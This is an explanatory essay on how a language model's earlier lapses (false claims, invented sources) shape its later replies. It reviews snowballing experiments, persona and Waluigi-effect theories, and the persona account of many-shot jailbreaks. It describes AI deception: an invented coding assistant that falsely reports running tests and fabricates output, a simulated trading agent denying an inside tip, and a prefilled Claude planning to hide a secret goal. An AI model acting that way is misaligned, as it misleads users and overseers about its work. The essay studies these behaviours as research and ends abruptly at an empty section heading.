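# How a language model's earlier deceptive statements shape what it says next

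## What a model sees of its own earlier words

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word is. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and they sometimes make false statements, such as citing a source that does not exist or reporting work they never did. The statement stays in the conversation under the assistant's name and is part of the input for every later reply. The model may then repeat it, defend it, add to it or take it back. Here, *lapse* means the first false or deceptive statement or action in the assistant's turns. Researchers disagree about how a lapse affects the rest of a conversation, and particularly about whether one lapse is enough to make an honest assistant persistently dishonest.

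### One text, continued token by token

Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before a chat reaches the model, software called a chat template joins all the messages into one long sequence, with special tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins. According to *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, a chat model only ever continues this sequence. If the template leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

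Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, sets out the steps. The tokens so far determine the model's internal state, the state determines a score for every possible next token, and a selection rule picks one. Usually the rule samples, so that a token with a probability of 10% comes up about one time in ten. The chosen token joins the sequence and the computation runs again. For a transcript T and a reply made of the tokens w₁, w₂, … wₙ, the probability of the whole reply is

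P(reply | T) = P(w₁ | T) × P(w₂ | T, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | T, w₁, … wₙ₋₁)

Every factor depends on T, and T includes whatever stands in the assistant's earlier turns, true or false.

The visible transcript is the main record a model has of what it did, because very little else carries over from one turn to the next. OpenAI's documentation describes each request to its models as independent and stateless, with earlier messages supplying the conversation's state. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* likewise tells developers to send the full history with each request by default.

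Shkolnikov tested this with a guessing game on two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Shkolnikov gave the model ten options in the prompt and told it to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point, and hence the same internal state, so no particular choice could exist yet. When later asked for the secret, the model gave answers that were spread over the ten options. When Shkolnikov instead stated in the prompt that the secret choice was number 8, the model put about 99.9% of its answer probability on 8. In another version, Shkolnikov picked an option by sampling and wrote it into the history. Later answers matched that option in about 99% of cases, and the models' explanations of why they had chosen it matched it too, although it had been picked by chance.

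A lapse can start the same way. The model samples an unlikely token, the sentence that starts with it turns out false, and that sentence is part of T from then on.

### What happens to the hidden reasoning

Many current models write private reasoning before they answer. That reasoning would be a second record of what the model was doing, but it is often gone by the next turn. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) describes how the template for Qwen-3, an open model family, deletes all reasoning from before the latest user message. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide from the period of GPT-5.5, shows the visible input and output, but not the reasoning, carrying over from step to step.

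Newer commercial models tend to keep their reasoning from earlier turns. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, that model family keeps reasoning from all turns by default, while earlier models kept only the current turn's. Anthropic's *Thinking* reports that Claude Opus models from 4.5 on and Sonnet models from 4.6 on also keep reasoning from all earlier turns, while the interface strips it for older models.

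The loss can matter a good deal. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) concerns a set of puzzle games in which the official test software threw away the model's reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol still had a list of its past moves and some brief notes, but none of the plans behind them. It scored 13.3% on the public games. With reasoning retained, and with summaries of old material in place of simple deletion, it scored 38.3%. (OpenAI reports the two changes together, so the share due to reasoning alone is unclear.)

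Suppose a model's private reasoning included a plan to invent a source. If the software strips that reasoning before the next turn, the transcript still contains the invented source but not the plan, and nothing marks the citation as a lie or a mistake. If the reasoning stays, the model can read its own plan. Results from models whose earlier reasoning is stripped may therefore not apply to models whose reasoning is kept, or vice versa.

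### Generated and prefilled turns

A *generated turn* is an assistant turn that the model being tested wrote in that conversation. A *prefilled turn* contains text that someone else put in the assistant's part. The model receives both as tokens after the same marker, and Anthropic's documentation states that earlier assistant messages need not come from Claude. Anthropic uses "prefill" more narrowly, for an unfinished final message that the model has to continue, and its models after Claude 4.5 reject this kind of prefill. The broader definition is needed for experiments on lapses, because the inserted statement is usually in an earlier turn.

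Why insert turns at all, when models produce falsehoods unaided? The trouble with natural lapses is that the conversations that contain them differ from the others in many ways. The questions may be harder or the user pushier, and a pushy user could cause both the first falsehood and the fifth. By writing the lapse in, a researcher can run the same conversation twice, once with the false statement and once with an honest one in its place, and compare:

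effect of the lapse = P(new falsehood | T with the lapse) − P(new falsehood | T with the honest statement)

Everything else in T stays fixed. The researcher can also hold the lapse fixed and vary the rest, such as the user's next question or what the assistant stands to lose.

In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used this kind of replacement to study ordinary task performance. They gave five models tasks in instalments over several turns, then replayed the same user messages with every assistant reply before the last replaced by the word "Acknowledged". Across 2,973 conversations, the final scores rose by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. This small gain might have come from the shorter text, so on a subset of 264 conversations they also repeated the placeholder until it matched the length of each original reply. In that subset, scores rose by 0.068 with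 the long placeholder and 0.069 with the short one, which makes length a poor explanation.

Li and colleagues next replaced one turn at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than when it was given the same task all at once. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the result, though most single replacements changed nothing. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) also found that removing the assistant's side of the history can partly restore performance in multi-turn mathematics. A model's earlier words can therefore make it worse at a task, but these results don't show that one lie leads to more.

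Inserting a sentence into a model's earlier turns has drawbacks. The model might hardly ever write that sentence itself, and some models can detect that a turn is not their own (*prefill awareness*). A prefilled turn also lacks the private reasoning that would have preceded a generated one. On the newest Claude models, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, if a developer edits a message that precedes stored reasoning, the interface returns an error unless the developer agrees to drop the affected reasoning. Anthropic introduced the rule to stop competitors from extracting that reasoning, but it also applies to researchers who want to alter one turn in the middle of a real conversation.

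### Error, falsehood and deception

An *error* is a false statement that the model cannot recognise as false, so it gives the same wrong answer when asked the same question in a fresh conversation. A *falsehood*, in the narrower sense that matters for lapses, is a statement the model can recognise as false, meaning that it rejects the statement when asked about it alone or that the transcript contains evidence against it. *Deception* is a statement that serves to mislead someone, and it need not be false. If a user asks whether a program works after today's changes, the answer "it worked yesterday" can be true and still mislead the user.

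Definitions of deception differ on whether it requires intent. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) adapts a definition from psychology and requires a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. *AI Deception* (2025) does not require intent, only a reproducible pattern in which false beliefs bring some advantage. Under this definition, even statements made with indifference to the truth can count if that indifference reliably brings an advantage, such as keeping users engaged. "Serves to mislead" is closer to this functional view. It leaves open whether a model intends anything, but a false statement alone is not enough to meet it.

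The extra demand is hard to check from a transcript. In another of Shkolnikov's experiments, the prompt contained an equipment log with seven warnings and asked whether the log had more than five, so the true answer was "yes". Shkolnikov read the model's scores for "yes" and "no" before sampling an answer. The usual sampling rule left the false answer possible in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen, and in those cases about one sampled answer in five was false. False answers came up even where the model had scored the true answer higher, and a transcript doesn't distinguish these from cases where it had scored the false answer higher.

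A preference for the false answer also doesn't show that the model is deceiving, since it may simply be wrong. A better test varies whether the listener already knows the truth, because there is little point in hiding something from a person who knows it. Shkolnikov tried this with a simulated trading system that had acted on an inside tip and then had to report to its manager. The models leaned more towards denying the tip when the manager did not know about it, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. This is decent evidence that the chance to mislead affected the answer, but the size of the effect depended heavily on wording. With negatively framed questions, it fell to 8 points for Gemma and 1 point for Qwen.

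A model's later answers are limited evidence of what it believed earlier. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* compares a model's answer to a hard question with its later answer to an easier one, and treats the later answer as evidence of what the model believed. Shkolnikov objects that the new question changes the text and therefore the model's state, so the second answer shows what the model favours now. If the model rejects its earlier claim, the test shows that it can recognise the claim as false at that point, but not that a matching belief was active when it made the claim.

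Human and automated readers of transcripts face the same gap. *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) had two language models judge 120 conversations for deception under one detailed set of rules. The judges passed almost the same share, 82% and 80%, but of the 36 conversations that at least one judge flagged, both flagged only 10. One judge was stricter about literal factual slips, and the other about mild concessions under pressure from the user. Fogliato and colleagues also note that a transcript rarely reveals whether an assistant invented a source or misrepresented a real one.

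### An invented example

In a made-up case, a user asks a coding assistant to fix a bug in a program and run the tests. The assistant edits the file but doesn't run the tests, then writes, "Fixed. I ran the full test suite and everything passes." The user replies, "Great, can you paste the test output? Also, unrelated, I'm on warfarin. Is ibuprofen fine for a headache?" Warfarin is a blood thinner, and taking ibuprofen with it raises the risk of bleeding.

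The assistant's next turn could go at least four ways:

- It retracts. "I have to correct myself: I edited the file but did not run the tests. I can run them now."
- It repeats the claim. "The tests all passed, so there is nothing in the output to worry about."
- It elaborates with new false details. "Here it is: 48 passed in 3.2 seconds, with one deprecation warning."
- It deceives about something unrelated. "Yes, ibuprofen is safe with warfarin", although the same model warns of bleeding when someone asks in a fresh conversation.

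These can overlap, since an assistant might admit to skipping the tests and still give the false medical answer. The made-up test output is an instance of *snowballing*, in which new false statements support an old one. Both the repetition and the made-up output concern the tests, but the answer about ibuprofen does nothing to support the false claim about them. If such answers became more common across many topics after the lapse, that would be evidence of a change of *character*, meaning a pattern of traits, such as honesty or dishonesty, that shows across subjects.

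In this example, the transcript contains the edit but no test run, so the evidence against the claim is in the model's input. To measure the claim's effect, a researcher could insert it as a prefilled turn in one copy of the transcript and "I have not run the tests yet" in another, then count the false answers about ibuprofen in each.

One explanation for why a model follows one falsehood with others is that it keeps its text coherent. After "I ran the full test suite", it is likely to continue as if the tests had run. Another is that the model infers from the first falsehood that the assistant is a liar, and so writes what a liar would say, even on unrelated topics such as medicine. A third is that the model hides the falsehood because admitting it would defeat an aim, such as getting the user to accept the work. Sceptics reply that the experiments produce much of the effect, since the experimenter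 often assigns the model's role, writes the first falsehood and supplies the motive to hide it.

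## First view: the model keeps its text coherent

Suppose someone asks a language model whether 9677 is a prime number, and the reply begins with "No". The number is prime, so the rest of the reply has to explain a false answer, and the most natural explanation is a pair of factors that don't exist. According to the coherence view, one falsehood leads to others because the model has learned to write plausible text, and an explanation that contradicts the answer right before it is implausible. Since this requires no motive or bad character, an innocent mistake should lead to false supporting claims as strongly as a lie does.

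### What training rewards

The argument starts from how developers train these models. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, write out the objective. A document of t tokens becomes t − 1 exercises. In each one the input is the text so far, s, and the right answer is the token that really came next, y. Training adjusts the model to make the average of

−log P(y | s)

as small as possible. This penalty is close to zero if the model gave the real next token a probability near 1, and large if it gave that token almost none. Truth doesn't appear in the formula. A model does well by matching what people tend to write after s, and people who have just written "No, it isn't prime" usually go on to name a factor.

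The probability of a reply is, as before, a product with one factor per token. With a for the first word of the reply to a question q, and e₁, … eₙ for the explanation, it becomes

P(a | q) × P(e₁ | q, a) × … × P(eₙ | q, a, e₁, … eₙ₋₁)

The factor P(a | q) does not include the explanation, so the model picks "Yes" or "No" before it writes any of the explanation. All the other factors include a, so every later word depends on that pick. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts with "No" 60% of the time and offers a pair of factors in 95% of those replies. Then 57% of all its replies contain a false factorisation. The same model might agree only 5% of the time when asked directly whether 13 divides 9677.

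The formula alone isn't enough to support the coherence view, though. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that any probability distribution over texts yields next-word probabilities like these, and that human speakers also produce one word at a time. By the same rules of probability, P("No" | q) is the sum of the probabilities of all replies that begin with "No". If a model gave nearly all its probability to true replies, that sum would be close to zero for a prime number, because every explanation that could follow "No" is false. So the coherence view must also explain why the model gets the first word wrong when it could have judged the explanation correctly.

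Kalai and colleagues offer a general reason for wrong answers. Most tests of language models give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so developers who optimise for those tests end up rewarding guesses. The best-known experiment on snowballing relies on a more specific reason.

### The snowballing experiments

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, named two conditions that should produce the effect. One is early commitment, where the prompt leads the model to answer before explaining. The other is a problem that takes several steps in sequence. Transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, do a limited amount of computation for each token. Given some standard conjectures in complexity theory, this means that no transformer can solve large enough cases of prime testing or route finding before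 writing its first word. It is unclear how large the cases must be, and so whether this limit applies to four-digit numbers.

Zhang and colleagues wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions, each designed so that a wrong answer would call for a specific and checkable false claim:

- **Primes.** Each question asks whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime. The correct answer is always "Yes", and a wrong "No" calls for a factorisation.
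- **Senators.** Each question asks whether any US senator both represented a certain state and attended a certain college. The correct answer is always "No", and a wrong "Yes" calls for a name.
- **Flights.** The prompt lists twelve one-way flights among fourteen cities and asks whether some series of flights connects two of them. The correct answer is always "No", and a wrong "Yes" calls for a flight that isn't on the list.

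Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4 and the GPT-3.5 model behind ChatGPT, always taking the most probable next token. The first token was "Yes" or "No" in 95.67% of GPT-4's replies and 98.40% of ChatGPT's. Average accuracy was 16.6% for GPT-4 and 39.87% for ChatGPT, and every wrong answer came with a justification. They then extracted the false claim from each justification and asked the same model about it in a new session.

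| Question set | ChatGPT: wrong answers | ChatGPT: own false claims it rejected | GPT-4: wrong answers | GPT-4: own false claims it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | 67.8% | 36.9% | 74.8% | 92.5% |
| Senators | 30.6% | 68.6% | 87.0% | 74.3% |
| Flights | 82.0% | 96.6% | 88.4% | 94.3% |
| Average | 60.13% | 67.37% | 83.40% | 87.03% |

(The paper's count for ChatGPT on senators is 98 of 153, which is 64% and not 68.6%. Using 64% would lower ChatGPT's average to about 66%.)

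The question about 9677 comes from this experiment. GPT-4 answered that the number was not prime and gave its factorisation as 13 × 745, which equals 9685. In a separate session, it correctly denied that 13 was a factor. In another reply, it named John P. Hale as a New Hampshire senator who had attended the University of Pennsylvania, but when asked separately where Hale went to college, it answered Bowdoin.

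The opening "No" may be a plain error, because GPT-4 perhaps couldn't tell in one step that 9677 is prime. The factorisation is a falsehood in the narrower sense, since the model rejects it when asked separately. Zhang and colleagues attribute such claims to consistency with the earlier mistake, not to a gap in knowledge. That inference depends on whether the model really recognises the claims as false when it rejects them.

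### Did the models simply prefer "No"?

Every false claim in the follow-up sessions had the same correct verdict. "Is 9677 divisible by 13?" calls for "No", and so do the questions about Hale's college and about a flight that isn't listed. A model that answered "No" to everything would seem to recognise all of its own mistakes. To rule this out, a researcher would also have to ask about true claims of the same kind, such as a real factor of a number that isn't prime, and compute

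discrimination = P("No" | false claim) − P("No" | true claim)

Zhang and colleagues measured only the first term, how often GPT-4 said "No" to false claims. Its 87% rate would be good evidence that it could tell false claims from true ones if it said "No" to only 5% of the true ones, but very weak evidence if it said "No" to 80% of them. The longer version that Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024) published under the same title also lacks a control with true claims.

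Biases of this kind are common in later models. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, asked four models the same questions in two formats, as yes/no questions and as a choice between two written-out options. The models leaned further towards the negative answer when they had to produce the word "No", and most of all when they lacked the relevant knowledge. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), which covers several models and tasks, also reports a lean towards "no" in English, whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement. But Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models and found strong preferences for "Yes" in some and for "No" in others. They measured each model's accuracy separately on questions where "Yes" is correct and questions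 where "No" is correct, then scored the model by the lower of the two. Only nine models beat chance.

A blanket preference for "No" can't explain all of Zhang's results. GPT-4 originally gave the wrong answer "Yes" to 87.0% of the senator questions and 88.4% of the flight questions. For a bias to explain this, GPT-4 would have to prefer "Yes" in the original questions and "No" in the follow-ups. That's possible, since the wording differs, but it's a more complicated explanation. Some rejections also contained a correct fact that a bias wouldn't supply, such as Hale's real college. And ChatGPT accepted most of its false factors, so in 2023 it wasn't answering "No" to every question about numbers.

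The prime-number questions are the weakest part of the evidence because a preference for "No" would produce both the wrong original answer and the apparent recognition of the error afterwards. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the tests in March 2024, GPT-3.5's error rate on primes had risen from 67.8% to 94.6%, and its rejection of its own false factors from 36.9% to 99.4%. GPT-4's error rate had reached 98.8%. A stronger preference for "No" on number questions would raise both the error rate and the rejection rate. GPT-3.5 may also have become better at division, but there is no way to tell without questions about true factors.

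A related problem affects the error rates. In a different study, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou also tested models on 500 primes and found that GPT-4 did far worse in June 2023 than in March. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, added 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes, and left out any with a factor below 30. The March version called almost every number prime, and the June version called almost every number composite. The model's default guess had changed, and neither version was any good at testing primes.

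Zhang's prime questions have the same flaw, so the 74.8% error rate mostly reflects which way GPT-4 guessed. I don't think this weakens the coherence view much, because a wrong guess can lead to snowballing just as well as a failed calculation can.

It does weaken the claim that the model made the mistake because the problem takes too many steps, since a model that always makes the same guess gets the first word wrong whether the problem is easy or hard.

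### What reduces snowballing

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the questions cut average errors from 83.40% to 3.87% for GPT-4 and from 60.13% to 9.40% for ChatGPT. Across all 1,500 questions, the number of wrong answers that GPT-4 supported with a claim it also rejected fell from 1,086 to 55. This fits the coherence view, because a model that reasons first has not yet written an answer that its reasoning would have to match.

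The tendency seems to persist with the new prompt. GPT-4 still made 58 mistakes, and in 55 of them it rejected its own supporting claim when asked about it separately. In one step-by-step reply, ChatGPT wrote that a city had three onward flights when it had two, and then listed a third flight that didn't exist.

The model may also have improved on primes partly by guessing differently. Narayanan and Kapoor found that the March version of GPT-4, when told to reason in steps, would list the primes it needed to try and then, without doing any division, say that none of them divided the number. A model that does this will get nearly every answer right on a test made up entirely of primes. But on senators and flights the improvement came from switching "Yes" to "No", so a preference for one word can't explain the improvement on all three sets.

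The 2024 version adds less encouraging results. With step-by-step prompting, LLaMA-2-70B-chat, an open model from Meta, still had an average error rate of about 67%. When Zhang and colleagues combined three problems into one question, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 again committed to answers too early, which led to error rates of 56.87% and 60.20%.

Changing how the model picks its tokens had little effect on its errors. A higher temperature makes less probable tokens more likely, but raising it from 0 to 0.9 only lowered GPT-4's error rate from 83.40% to 81.67%. Beam search tracks several candidate texts and compares their total probabilities, so a reply with a better opening could in principle overtake one with a bad opening. With ten candidates, LLaMA-2 did better on questions about primes and worse on questions about senators, and its average didn't change.

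Zhang and colleagues suggest that the deeper cause is the training text. Writers correct their drafts before publishing, so few of the documents show someone making a claim and then taking it back. The researchers propose, but didn't test, training on examples that contain a wrong solution, a phrase like "Sorry, that was incorrect", and then the right solution.

### Models that reason before they answer

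A current reasoning model can answer the question about 9677 by dividing it by each of the 25 primes below its square root, so the original questions are now mostly of historical interest. It matters more whether such models recover from a false step in their own reasoning.

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, tested this on five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, all trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. They inserted a passage at the start of a model's private reasoning and let the model continue. The larger models identified reasoning about an irrelevant question almost perfectly when asked separately, but mostly continued it when it appeared in their own reasoning. Across all types of inserted passage, the largest drop in accuracy was 92% of the original value. Yang and colleagues read 30 of the 70-billion-parameter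 model's failures after short irrelevant passages, and in 28 of them the model had continued the irrelevant reasoning.

This resembles Zhang's result, since the models could spot the problem when judging the passage separately but still followed it when it was inserted into their own reasoning. It isn't quite snowballing, because an irrelevant passage need not contain a false claim. When the inserted reasoning addressed the right question but contained mistakes, the models were poor at spotting them even when judging it separately, so part of that failure may be ordinary error. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the passage raised accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points for incorrect reasoning and for full-length reasoning about a slightly altered question, but accuracy still reached at most about half its normal level.

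The evidence is weaker when nothing is inserted into the model's text. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports that the final accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter model dropped by 40% on average when its first reasoning step was wrong. Some of this drop could be because hard questions cause both bad first steps and bad final answers, but it was still 33% among the easier questions.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied long factual answers from Qwen3 models. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely. The larger model was still less likely to make a false claim in either case. After a true claim, the chance of a false one was 74% in the smallest model and 29% in the larger one, which implies roughly 80% and 50% after a false claim.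 Chakrabarti also intervened on the words between two claims, using a stronger model's probabilities to make tokens less likely where the two models disagreed to an unusual degree. This prevented 21% to 60% of the second false claims. The words after a false claim evidently affect whether the next claim is false, but the stronger model may also have helped in ways unrelated to the earlier mistake.

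A model may also settle on an answer before it writes out its reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), researchers could read a model's final answer from its internal activity before it had written any reasoning. When they pushed that activity towards a wrong answer, the model sometimes invented facts to support it, which fits the coherence view. In other cases the reasoning didn't support the answer at all. Similarly, *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) reports that an open-weight model often reasoned soundly and then gave an answer that didn't follow from its reasoning, which a strong drive for coherence should have prevented.

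Models don't always commit to an answer early, either. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) reports that on puzzles with several valid solutions, three models typically became 90% committed to their final solution only after 40% to 80% of the reasoning, depending on the model and puzzle size.

The order of answer and reasoning seems to matter in itself. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that a structured reasoning method lost its benefit when the prompt forced the conclusion to come first. Diffusion language models allow a cleaner test because they fill in many positions of a text in parallel, so they can settle the answer before the reasoning that appears above it. In *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026), researchers delayed either the answer or a token of the reasoning by the same amount. Delaying the answer gave better accuracy in all three models tested. The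 setup made the models settle their answers much earlier than they normally would, so the effect in ordinary use is probably smaller.

### What the view predicts

In the invented coding example, the assistant has falsely claimed that it ran the full test suite. If the model is only keeping its text coherent, it should be more likely to repeat the claim and to make up test output when the user asks for it. But it should be no more likely to give a false answer about ibuprofen and warfarin, because the truth about the two drugs doesn't contradict the claim about the tests.

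The view also implies that the reason for a false statement has little effect on what the model says next. If the words are the same, the model should support them with the same falsehoods whether they were a careless mistake, a deliberate lie, or a sentence inserted by an experimenter. What the assistant stands to lose should matter only where it changes which reply would sound natural. A phrase like "But wait" should make a retraction more likely, because a correction naturally follows it.

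Sun and colleagues describe a looser mechanism that would spread falsehoods a little further. They measure how strongly a piece of input text s raises the chance of an output o:

Ψ(o, s) = log [ P(o in the output | s in the input) / P(o in the output) ]

In their example, adding "he never watched the Lion King" to a text about an unnamed singer makes "Elton John" more likely because Elton John wrote songs for that film, even though the sentence isn't evidence that he is the singer. If snowballing works by association like this, a false claim about tests could also make falsehoods about related matters, such as code reviews, more likely, even when they don't support the original claim. Association would still give no reason to expect a false answer about medicine.

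These predictions hold only if coherence means agreement with what the text has already claimed. Speakers in human writing also tend to behave consistently, and a character who lies early in a novel will often lie again later about something else. If a plausible continuation has to fit the speaker as well as the claim, a lie about the tests could make a lie about ibuprofen more likely.

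## Second view: the model infers what kind of speaker it is

In the invented coding transcript, the assistant reports a test run that never happened. A reader learns from this that the assistant makes things up. According to the character view, a language model infers something similar about the speaker of the assistant's turns, and then continues as that speaker, even on unrelated subjects such as ibuprofen.

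### Many possible speakers

Language models learn from text by many authors, some of whom lie. A model can predict the next sentence of a forum post better if it can tell from the earlier sentences whether the author is a doctor or a prankster. Simulator theory, which writers on AI safety developed online from 2022, builds on this by separating the model from the speakers whose words it produces, much as the laws of physics are separate from the people who move according to them. On this view, a speaker's failure at a task doesn't show that the model has the same weakness.

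Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, illustrate the idea with the game of twenty questions. A chat assistant that has agreed to think of an object hasn't settled on one. It gives answers that fit its earlier answers, and if the player asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the assistant may name a different object that fits just as well. Shkolnikov's guessing game is an experimental version of this, in which no secret choice existed until it appeared in the text. Shanahan and colleagues suggest that the assistant's role works the same way, with many speakers possible at the start of a conversation and some becoming less plausible with each turn.

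On this account, the model itself can't lie, because it has no literal beliefs or intentions, but it can play a speaker who lies. Shanahan and colleagues mainly had base models in mind, which are trained to predict text but haven't had the further training that turns them into assistants.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend the idea to finished assistants such as Anthropic's Claude. They propose that the first phase of training gives a model a range of possible speakers. Each example in later training then raises the odds of speakers who would have given that reply and lowers the odds of the others. Several speakers remain possible after training, so on this account the conversation itself could shift the odds further. Marks and colleagues explain many-shot jailbreaks this way. These prompts contain a long series of examples in which the assistant obeys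 harmful requests, and enough of them provide overwhelming evidence that this assistant obeys every request.

Most of the evidence for this view is about training rather than conversations. When researchers trained models to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests, the models also began to express a desire to harm people. The two behaviours have little in common, except that a person who does one is more likely to do the other. When the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, the same code did not have this effect, presumably because writing it no longer suggested malice.

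If lapses work the same way, a false statement that the user asked for, say as part of a game, should do little to make later answers dishonest. On the coherence view, the request should matter less, because the false statement is in the text either way. But the results on insecure code come from changing a model's weights, not its prompt, so they don't establish that bad examples in a prompt have the same broad effect (*broad in-context misalignment*).

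Marks and colleagues give one example with inserted text. They started a private thought for Claude Opus 4, ending in the words "my secret goal of". The model named making paperclips as the goal, reasoned about how to hide it, and gave the user an ordinary-looking answer. Any sensible continuation had to name some secret goal, so the coherence view can explain why the model named one. The choice of paperclips is better evidence for the character view, because making them is a stock goal in stories about dangerous AI, and it is hard to see how Claude's training as an assistant could have rewarded it.

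Another example from Marks and colleagues fits this view less well. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it reasoned privately that this was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then immediately retracted the answer and apologised. If a falsehood makes the speaker look unreliable, a prompt retraction is not the most obvious continuation. Marks and colleagues suspect that the model was trying, clumsily, to combine two ideas about the assistant: that it tends to answer "No" to simple arithmetic questions, and that it is knowledgeable. They may be right, but if a break in character can be explained as a clumsy attempt to stay in character, it is hard to name a result that would count against the view.

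### How much one falsehood proves

Bayes' rule makes the view more precise. It gives the effect of new evidence on the odds between two hypotheses. With F for a false statement,

P(liar | F) / P(honest | F) = [P(liar) / P(honest)] × [P(F | liar) / P(F | honest)]

The first factor on the right is the odds before the statement. The second is how many times more often a liar makes such a statement than an honest speaker does.

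As an example with invented numbers, suppose the odds that a speaker is a liar start at 1 to 99. Suppose also that half of a liar's statements are false, while an honest speaker gets 2% wrong. One falsehood multiplies the odds by 0.5 / 0.02 = 25, which makes them 25 to 99, a probability of about 20%. A second falsehood makes them 625 to 99, or about 86%. A true statement multiplies the odds by 0.5 / 0.98, or about 0.51, so about five true statements cancel one falsehood.

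The chance that the next statement is false combines the two speakers:

P(next F) = P(liar) × 0.5 + P(honest) × 0.02

| Statements so far | Probability of a liar | Chance that the next statement is false |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2.5% |
| One false | 20% | 11.7% |
| One false, then five true | 0.9% | 2.4% |
| Two false | 86% | 43% |
| Three false | 99.4% | 49.7% |

In this example, one falsehood makes the next statement almost five times as likely to be false, but that statement is still true 88% of the time. An experiment could therefore find that a lapse has a large relative effect even in an assistant that nearly always goes back to telling the truth.

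Averages across conversations could also mislead. Suppose a researcher inserts the same falsehood into many copies of a conversation and lets the model continue each one. The model's later statements are further evidence about the speaker, so each copy drifts towards one speaker or the other. In the long run, the speaker would lie half the time in about 20% of the copies and be back to normal in the other 80%. If every copy instead became slightly less honest, that would be evidence against this version of the view.

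Two kinds of speaker are too few, however, because a wrong date could come from someone careless as well as from a liar. Suppose the speaker is careful with a probability of 90%, careless with 9% and a liar with 1%, and that these speakers make false statements 1%, 20% and 50% of the time, respectively. After one falsehood, the probabilities are 28% for careful, 56% for careless and 16% for a liar. Carelessness is then the best explanation, and a careless speaker would presumably admit the mistake when the user pointed it out. Lying becomes the best explanation only if a careless person would rarely make the false statement, and a false claim to have run a test comes closer to meeting that condition than a wrong date does.

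### The argument for permanent collapse

Nardo (2023), in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, took the view much further and argued that a chat assistant will sooner or later turn into its opposite and stay that way. The name comes from Waluigi, the villainous double of the hero Luigi in Nintendo's video games. Nardo's example is a chatbot whose prompt shows it saying that it hates croissants. The speaker may hate them (the "luigi"), or may love them and be pretending otherwise (the "waluigi"). The model gives weight to both possibilities and updates between them in a roughly Bayesian way.

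Nardo gives three reasons why the character could be a secret croissant lover. Rules tend to appear in text near accounts of people breaking them, and heroes in stories tend to have opponents with the opposite traits. Once a prompt has described a character in detail, specifying the reverse also takes very little extra information. A prompt that emphasizes honesty might therefore make a hidden liar more plausible.

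The argument depends on an asymmetry in the evidence. A secret croissant lover can condemn croissants for a hundred turns, so those statements do little to rule him out. But one compliment permanently rules out a speaker who truly hates croissants, because he would never praise them. In the formula above, P(F | honest) is zero, so a single falsehood makes it certain that the speaker is a liar. Nardo concluded that one line of dialogue is enough to trigger the collapse, and that it will happen in any conversation that is long enough.

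Suppose a conversation is a chain with two states, normal and bad. A normal turn is followed by a bad one 1% of the time, and a bad turn is always followed by another bad one. The chance that n turns in a row are all normal is 0.99ⁿ, which is 37% for 100 turns and 5% for 300. Every conversation that continues long enough therefore enters the bad state and stays there.

As evidence, Nardo pointed to Sydney, the Bing chatbot that Microsoft released in early 2023. In a collection of examples of its bad behaviour, Sydney switched from polite to rude and never switched back. This is weak evidence because people chose those conversations for going wrong, and a chat where Sydney was rude once and then recovered would have been much less interesting to share.

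Nardo also doubted that training on human ratings could remove hidden liars, because a liar who behaves well under observation earns the same ratings as an honest speaker. This is sound in Bayesian terms, since examples that both speakers would have produced leave the odds between them unchanged. But it isn't enough to support Nardo's further claim that such training may make matters worse. As one commenter on the essay objected, a liar who acts exactly like an honest speaker throughout training gains no advantage over the honest speaker.

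### Why collapse need not happen, or last

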